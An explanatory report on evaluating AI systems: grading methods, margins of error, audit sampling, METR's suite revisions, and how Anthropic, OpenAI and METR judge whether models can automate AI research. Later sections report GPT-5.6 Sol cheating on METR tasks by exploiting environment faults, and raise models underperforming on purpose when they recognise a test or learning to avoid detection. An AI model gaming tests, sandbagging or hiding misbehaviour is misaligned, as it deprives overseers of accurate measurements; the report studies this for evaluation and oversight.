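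Different requirements usually need different graders. Anthropic's rule is to use programs where possible, AI judges where necessary, and people sparingly, to check the other two. An AI judge that looks for the warning about clause 31, for example, should be allowed to answer "Unknown" instead of guessing. Anthropic also suggests grading each dimension with a separate call to the judge.

The company then has to combine the results. It could make some requirements compulsory and award points for the rest, as in FrontierCode. Anthropic favours partial credit because a support agent that identifies a customer's problem but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a developer see progress, but the customer still has no refund, so a report should also give the share of tasks that the system completed in full.

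The International Network warns that the decision to automate grading can change what a suite measures, because it favours whatever a machine can score easily. It recommends justifying the choice to automate and checking the automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample. Of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*, 81.3% used exact matching for at least some of their scoring and 40.7% used it exclusively, while only 13.0% used any human ratings.

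### Trying the tasks and reading the outputs

Before testing an AI system, the company should ask a few lawyers to write summaries under the same instructions. If two good lawyers interpret a request differently, the request needs rewriting. Their work also provides a baseline. Without one, the company can't tell whether a pass rate of 60% is alarming or excellent. METR's maintainers, for example, rejected nearly a third of the human fixes, so the human pass rate was just over two thirds. Only 32.4% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* included a comparison with people.

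The first run of the AI system should be small, because its main purpose is to expose mistakes in the suite. According to Anthropic, a task that a leading model fails on all 100 attempts is more often broken than too hard. The only way to be sure is to read the transcripts, the complete records of what the system read, wrote and did.

There are usually too many transcripts to read in full. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends sampling transcripts of different lengths, along with those that contain error messages or nearly reached the step limit. It also recommends looking at suspiciously quick successes and at systems that solve hard tasks but fail easy ones. For example, if a system wrote a good summary of a 60-page contract after opening only the first page, its transcript would be worth checking, since the system might have found the reference solution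 somewhere.

A developer can then count how often a behaviour occurs in successful and unsuccessful runs, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends. If agents searched online for the answers in many successful runs but few unsuccessful ones, the successes would be doubtful. A language model can do the labelling once people have checked its labels on transcripts that were not used to write its instructions.

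Reading outputs can reveal problems in an evaluation that greatly affect its scores. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a suite that tests whether AI systems can reproduce research results. An Anthropic researcher found overly rigid grading, ambiguous tasks and some tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly. The score rose to 95% after fixes and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools). The new scaffold presumably accounts for some of the 53-point increase.

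Scaffolds can greatly affect scores. For Terminal-Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, Gorinova and colleagues list nine leaderboard entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6, with scores from 58.0% to 79.8%. Different organisations built the nine scaffolds, and some may have put more effort into this suite than others. Still, a report that names only the model omits the scaffold, which can change the score by 20 points. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the provider and every setting, and to keep the full transcripts.

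### How many tasks, and how many trials?

If a system passes a fraction p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The 95% margin of error is about twice this. At a pass rate of 70%, the margin is about 4 points with 500 tasks and 13 points with 50. A suite of 50 tasks can therefore show that a change has ruined the product, but it can't reliably detect a five-point improvement. Under the International Network's suggested split, a suite of 500 tasks leaves only 100 to 150 for the reported score, which gives a margin of 7 to 9 points. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a company with few tasks might sensibly use a smaller share of them for tuning.

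Comparing two systems on the same tasks is more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. Suppose system A passes 70% of 500 tasks and system B passes 73%. If each attempted a different set of 500, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.6 points, and B's three-point lead could easily be due to chance. If they attempted the same 500, there might be 20 tasks that only A passed, 35 that only B passed, and 445 on which they had the same result. The margin would then fall to about 2.9 points, so B would probably be better. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, found that pairing results in this way was generally more efficient on data from WMT's translation contests.

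The standard error above treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection. NIST's *New Report*, which introduced statistical guidance in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all the similar questions that might have been in it. The usual margin is too wide for accuracy on the benchmark itself. A system that always passes the same 350 tasks out of 500 and always fails the other 150 scores 70% on that suite with no uncertainty. The four-point margin applies to its performance on similar tasks, because another 500 might be easier or harder.

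Running each task five times wouldn't narrow the margin for this system, since the results would never change. But if a system had a 70% chance of passing each task, five trials per task would give 2,500 independent results and reduce the margin to 1.8 points. Real systems are usually somewhere in between. NIST uses a statistical model to separate the variation between tasks from the variation between attempts at the same task.

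A company can send a lawyer the contracts that its AI system always gets wrong, provided it can recognise them, but it can't do this if the failures occur at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) therefore asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that consistency and other aspects of reliability had improved much less than accuracy.

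Repeated trials are separate evidence only if each starts from a clean environment. If ten trials fail because the same computer ran out of memory, the failures are evidence of one fault in the test setup and tell us nothing about the model. All these calculations take a few lines of code, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

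### METR repairs its suite

Suites need repairs long after their first use. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes a revision of the software tasks that METR uses to estimate time horizons. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It had generally removed or changed tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring contained an error, or a system could easily get the points without doing the work. Forty of the updates changed a task's definition, and 26 changed the estimate of how long it takes a person. (Thirteen changed both.)

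METR particularly needed long tasks, because the best models were passing most of the short ones. It increased the number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With the new tasks, the upper limit on Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated how long the other 26 would take. The narrower range doesn't account for possible errors in those estimated times.

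The revision also changed METR's estimates of progress. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time of horizons fell from 165 days to 131. The models had not changed, and METR found that its move to new testing software had only a small effect. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and concludes that it should define more precisely which tasks the suite is meant to represent.

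Comparing results from different versions of a suite can be very misleading. GPT-5's time horizon was about 1.5 times o3's on METR's old suite and 1.8 times on the new one, but comparing GPT-5's new figure with o3's old one gives 2.3 times. METR reran 14 of the 33 models it had tested before so that readers could compare results from the same suite. The International Network recommends numbering versions as software developers do, with a new main number whenever the design changes significantly.

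Tasks that every system passes can't be used to compare systems, but developers can still use them to detect when something has broken. Anthropic moves such tasks into a regression suite, which should have a pass rate close to 100%. The harder suite then needs new tasks. Qodo, a code-review company, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model one attempt at short problems, while the model had improved mainly at longer ones.

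### Exact checks as a gate

The simplest way to combine the two methods is to send experts only work that has passed an exact check. Suppose the company's system summarises 1,000 contracts, and 700 of the summaries pass the checks on length, dates and figures. A lawyer takes an hour or two to review each summary, so skipping the other 300 saves at least 300 hours.

A gate works best when any work that fails it is unacceptable, as with code that won't run. An overly strict check makes a bad gate because it rejects good summaries, such as those that give the cap as "half a million pounds", before the lawyers can see them. Gorinova and colleagues would block work only on a clear pass-or-fail result. They would use reviewers' comments, customer complaints and later bug fixes to improve the system and its checks. The company can also send the lawyers a few of the rejected summaries, much as METR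 did with 31 patches that had failed their tests.

### Auditing a random sample

A gate still leaves 700 summaries for the lawyers to read. If the company only wants to know how many of the 1,000 they would accept, they can review a random 100, whether or not those summaries passed the checks. Suppose that 72 of the 100 passed, and the lawyers accept 46. In this sample, the checks gave a score 26 points too high. The company can subtract the same amount from the pass rate for all 1,000:

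70 − (72 − 46) = 44%

The correction is right on average however poor the checks are, because the sample measures how far they are from the lawyers' verdicts. Running the checks on more summaries without the correction doesn't make the estimate right on average. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) gives an example in which a system's true accuracy is 73.3% but an automatic rater would estimate it at 70%. With 5,000 automatic ratings, the margin of error is about 1.3 points, so the true figure is far outside it. With 100 human ratings, the estimate is right on average but has a margin of nearly 9 points.

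How much the checks help depends on how often they match the lawyers' verdicts. Suppose the two differ on 30 of the 100 summaries. The lawyers rejected 28 that had passed, perhaps because they left out clause 31, and accepted two that had failed. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then

√((0.30 − 0.26²)/100) = 4.8 points

If the company had used only the 100 verdicts, its estimate would have been 46% with a standard error of 5.0 points. Running the checks on the other 900 summaries barely improved the estimate.

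Suppose the lawyers reject six of the 72 summaries that passed and agree with the checks on all the others. The corrected estimate is 70 − 6 = 64%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. Without the checks, the lawyers would need to review about 400 summaries to reach the same precision.

The company can get a slightly more precise estimate from the first sample by treating passes and failures separately. The lawyers accepted 44 of the 72 summaries that passed (61%) and two of the 28 that failed (7%). Applying these rates to the 700 passes and 300 failures gives an estimate of 45%, with a standard error of about 4.3 points. Gao and colleagues show that the best possible saving in human labels is roughly the square of the correlation between the human and automatic scores. Here the correlation is 0.49, so the checks save about 24% of the lawyers' work. In the second case it is 0.87, and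 they save about 75%.

This is why tests are of limited help in measuring what maintainers think of code. METR's maintainers accepted only about 39% of the patches that passed the tests, so a pass was weak evidence that they would accept a patch. In an audit of similar patches, test results would only slightly reduce the number of expert reviews needed.

More elaborate methods exist, but they may not be worth the extra effort. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024), in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*, improved the basic correction by first sorting the work into groups. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the sorting alone. They grouped answers with similar automatic scores, had people rate the same proportion of each group, and weighted each group's average rating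 by its size. With ten groups, the best further correction of the kind they tested reduced the mean squared error by only 1.00–5.27%.

Liu and colleagues also tried allocating more of the human ratings to some groups than to others. This sometimes helped, but it could also increase the error, because an AI judge may be confident about answers on which people's ratings vary widely. More accurate scores didn't always make it easier to identify the best system. Having people rate the same proportion of each group is a sensible default.

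The sample has to be random within each group. If the company sent the lawyers only summaries that looked suspicious, it would greatly overestimate how often the checks are wrong. The company should also audit each system separately, since a new model may make different mistakes from the old one. The correction brings the score closer to the lawyers' standard, including any mistakes they make, so if they also tend to miss clause 31, the corrected score will still be too high.

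### Following up the disagreements

The 30 disagreements in the first audit can also help find faults in the suite. The 28 summaries that passed the checks but that the lawyers rejected may point to a missing requirement. If most of them leave out an exclusion of liability, the company can add a check for exclusions. The two that failed the checks but that the lawyers accepted may point to a check that is too strict or an answer key that is wrong. Another lawyer should settle each case without knowing which verdict came from the program, because the first lawyer may have made the mistake.

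Developers can find other suspect tasks without experts. NIST's statistical model estimates how difficult each question is for the AI models that have attempted it, and an unexpectedly difficult question may be faulty. When NIST applied this method to GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions labelled by difficulty, the labels only weakly predicted which questions were hard for the AI models. This could mean that different questions are hard for people and AI models, or that some of the labels are wrong.

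Reviewing only the summaries on which the checks and the lawyers disagree will miss any fault they share, so it is also worth reviewing a few on which they agree. Investigating only a model's failures can also inflate its score, as may have happened in the physics audit.

After the company repairs its checks, it needs a new random sample for the next audit. It adjusted the checks to fit the lawyers' verdicts on these 100 summaries, so the checks will agree with the lawyers more often on these than on the other 900.

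### Which method for which purpose?

A developer who tests every change to a product needs results within minutes and can't wait for experts. Descript runs one suite for these tests and another for quality, and has people periodically check the AI judges. In a comparison of models, the most important requirements are that each model attempts the same tasks under the same conditions and that the experts auditing the work don't know which model produced it.

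A decision on release depends more on rare, serious mistakes, which an average score can hide. If lawyers read 100 random summaries and find no dangerous ones, the true rate of dangerous summaries could still be as high as 3%. They would have to read about 300 and find none to lower that limit to 1%. Most companies can't afford enough expert reviews to rule out a fault that occurs once in 10,000 summaries, so they have to search for such faults deliberately and keep monitoring the product after release.

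| Purpose | Exact checks | Expert judgement | Result to act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily regression testing | Run on every change, using tasks the system normally passes | Read new failures, and recheck AI judges from time to time | Any task that starts to fail repeatedly |
| Comparing models | Run the same tasks several times for each model | Judge a random sample of each model's work without knowing its source | The difference between the models, with its margin of error |
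| Deciding on release | Use as a gate for compulsory requirements | Review a random sample, including some work that failed the gate, and search separately for dangerous mistakes | The share of acceptable work, and the number and severity of serious faults |

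## How do AI developers judge dangerous capabilities when tests run out?

Most evaluations are meant to show what a system can do. Before a release, developers also want evidence that a model can't do certain things, such as carry out AI research without people. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a company that believes its model is below a threshold has to explain why.

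Automated AI research is the main case here. If an AI system could do the work of the people who build it, progress might become too fast for anyone to make the resulting systems safe. Anthropic also treats this ability as an early sign that AI could automate research in other fields.

### Why failing an easy test is informative

Suppose developers worry that a system could do a junior AI researcher's job, and they test whether it can reproduce a simple experiment in an hour. Almost any system that could do the job would pass, so a system that fails probably can't do it. Passing is much weaker evidence that a system can do the job, which also involves choosing experiments, noticing odd results and working for weeks with little supervision.

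Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Say a developer starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that a model can do the job. A model that can do it passes the test 98% of the time, but one that can't still passes 90% of the time, because models have become good at short tasks. If the model fails, the chance that it can do the job is

(0.1 × 0.02) / (0.1 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 2%

If it passes, the chance rises only from 10% to 11%.

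A failure counts for this much only if the developer tested the model properly, with clear instructions, working tools and enough time. If faulty tools ruin half of all attempts, regardless of the model's ability, a failure lowers the chance only from 10% to 9%. A model might also do badly on purpose if it recognises the test.

Once models pass the easy tests, the developer loses its best evidence that they are safe but gains little evidence that they are dangerous, so somebody has to make a judgement.

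### Anthropic asks 16 employees

Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6, so the company's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes the questions. The crucial one was whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an L4, an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, within three months and with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

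Eleven people chose that answer. Anthropic messaged the other five and concluded that they either had a different or easier threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

In its review, published in May, METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not agree that the survey had shown this. One serious problem was that an employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result is compatible with a substantial risk. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

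METR treated the small sample as a lesser problem. Even if the 16 had been a random sample and all had given the lowest answer, about a fifth of the staff could still have disagreed. A larger survey would reduce that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help if most employees were wrong in the same direction. METR's earlier trials with software developers had made it doubt that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work. It was especially sceptical that people could estimate the most a model might achieve when they had hardly used the model.

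The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey began by telling staff that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" ASL-4, a higher safety level in Anthropic's policy, and its key table was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk. This could also have biased the result, since nobody who had underestimated the model was asked to reconsider. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations, but had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

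One of the five never answered the question directly, but Anthropic had counted this person as a "no". The correct result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR wrote a second version of its review on the assumption that Anthropic would correct the count. Anthropic sent METR more internal evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not sufficient. Anthropic had predicted that such assessments would "become substantially more ambiguous in the future".

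METR's more basic objection to the threshold was that AI could be dangerous in this way without completely replacing researchers. If AI ran every experiment and people only chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR judged the risk to be very low because of its own testing and because the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. That record is good evidence, but a company can't have it yet when it decides whether to release a model.

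### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's own testing centres on time horizons. To estimate one, METR runs the model on software tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

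According to the reference page *METR Benchmarking*, METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would succeed at three-hour tasks 80% of the time. The 80% horizon would matter more to a manager deciding what to delegate without checking.

The estimate becomes unreliable when a model can do nearly everything in the suite. A model that succeeds on 80% of 16-hour tasks, the longest in the suite, has a horizon of 64 hours if b is 1 but 256 hours if b is 0.5, and only longer tasks could show which is right.

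### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR ran into this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and cheating made it much worse. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts.

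| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given; beyond the suite's reliable range |

The first estimate is about a day and a half of work and the last is nearly seven weeks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work, is so high partly because excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

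Counting cheating as failure makes sense on a leaderboard, where a model shouldn't gain from breaking the rules. It is less cautious in a safety decision, because a model that took a shortcut on a task it could have done honestly is scored as failing, and its horizon comes out too low. Counting cheating as success can make the horizon too high, since the model may have cheated because it couldn't do the task. Leaving the attempts out is fair only if the tasks the model cheated on were no harder for it than other tasks of the same length, which seems unlikely if models cheat when they are stuck. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the result depends partly on the test setup.

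METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research and fell below the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This judgement was reasonable, but arguing from a trend is least reliable when progress departs from it, which is also when a warning would matter most.

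METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if a future model misbehaved much less, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. A falling rate of cheating could therefore be good or bad news, and METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't show which.

### Measuring the pace of research

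By July 2026 Anthropic's policy had a threshold that didn't depend on any particular task. As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automation by AI rather than more computing power or other inputs.

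The company's next risk report came out in August. According to a summary for security specialists, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but was less confident in that rating because the best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models. Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

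The private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company thought the true figure was more likely to be below this estimate than above it, but could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The uncertainty in these estimates is far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2, so "not yet" was misleadingly precise.

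METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The fullest summary is Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a multiple closer to 1.3 or 3.

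The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

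Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who can test only public models would therefore see less acceleration.

"Twice as fast" also assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement anywhere on the index. This is hardest to confirm at the top, because Anthropic's models already score near the maximum on many of the benchmarks behind the index. Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work.

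METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Readers can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. The assessment was based largely on measurements, but the public saw mainly METR's expert judgement.

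### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argues that this figure is consistent with a doubling in the pace of progress, although it sounds absurd next to it.

Better models come from more computing power and better methods. If the growth of computing power hasn't sped up, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to go twice as fast. Improving methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the effective amount of work has to rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of four to nine. The easy improvements also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that doubling the pace today would take about ten times as much effective work.

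Cotra calls this very uncertain, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that work and experiments matter equally. If researchers' work accounted for two thirds instead of half, the initial requirement would be about three to five times. The match with the staff's figure is therefore weak evidence that they can judge their own productivity. The result does show why a survey about personal productivity doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

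Outside experts had trouble with the same question. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The plausible range is 1.3 to 3, so the public evidence can't show which of them is right.

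### OpenAI counts completed tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates that agents inside the company completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The results varied greatly by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex tasks involving inference code, which runs a finished model.

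The average success rate over such different tasks can rise even if the agents don't improve. If researchers used equal numbers of these two kinds of task, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. With four checks for every coding task, they would succeed 68% of the time.

The grading matters as much as the mix of tasks. A program can confirm that code runs, but only a researcher can judge whether an experiment tested the idea behind it. Research tasks seldom have an answer key, so a figure like 46% means little unless readers know who or what decided that a task was complete.

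OpenAI also tracks lines of code changed, the number of experiments, researchers' views of AI and its own version of the capability index. The first two measure activity, but a lab can double both without learning anything more.

### Harder tests and outside reviewers

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Failure on harder tasks would again help to rule out dangerous capabilities, but timing people on such tasks is slow, and METR had done so for only a few of its longest tasks. Measuring a horizon of 270 hours would require tasks that take people perhaps 500 hours. Timing one person on each of 20 such tasks would take 10,000 hours of skilled work. Even if all 20 people worked at once, it would take three months, and horizons would grow by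 about 60% in that time at the 131-day doubling time that METR estimated in January.

Unsolved problems need no answer key, and a model can't have memorised the solution. Solving a famous one is strong evidence that a model has a capability, but failing to solve it is very weak evidence that the model lacks that capability, because everyone else has failed too. Each problem becomes much less useful once somebody publishes a solution.

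Testing a model on a problem that researchers have solved but not published avoids some of these difficulties. A page of notes titled *METR* describes such a test, in which Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights behind an unpublished machine-learning result, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated that the work would take an experienced research engineer between several days and a week. It also found that Mythos Preview judged the quality of ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions, none of which a count of insights would have shown.

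Combined indices such as AECI remain useful after some of their benchmarks are exhausted, and they suit a threshold defined by the rate of progress. They help much less with a question like Anthropic's original one, whether a model could replace a researcher, because no score on the index corresponds to that ability.

Trials with human participants come closest to measuring what AI developers want to know. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the AI system, then compare how much each group gets done. But a trial can take longer than the time between model releases, and METR has already had trouble finding software developers willing to risk being assigned to work without AI. Trials also measure how much a model helps people, so they could miss dangers from a model that needs no human help.

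Someone still has to weigh the evidence from all of these methods, which is an argument for having people outside the company do it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot review of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its redactions hid nothing important to the conclusions except where METR noted it. Access to Anthropic's private report in August also let METR see how close the company's estimate was to the threshold.

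METR's independence has limits, though. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Companies can withdraw that access, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged it might lose some if it criticised redactions. Anthropic could have vetoed the spring review, though it removed nothing. OpenAI could have blocked any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on private information. METR warned the public not to treat that evaluation as robust oversight.

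For this kind of purpose, the right to publish a verdict probably matters more than another month of access. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the full October assessment, which would let someone other than METR and Anthropic compare the verdict with the evidence.
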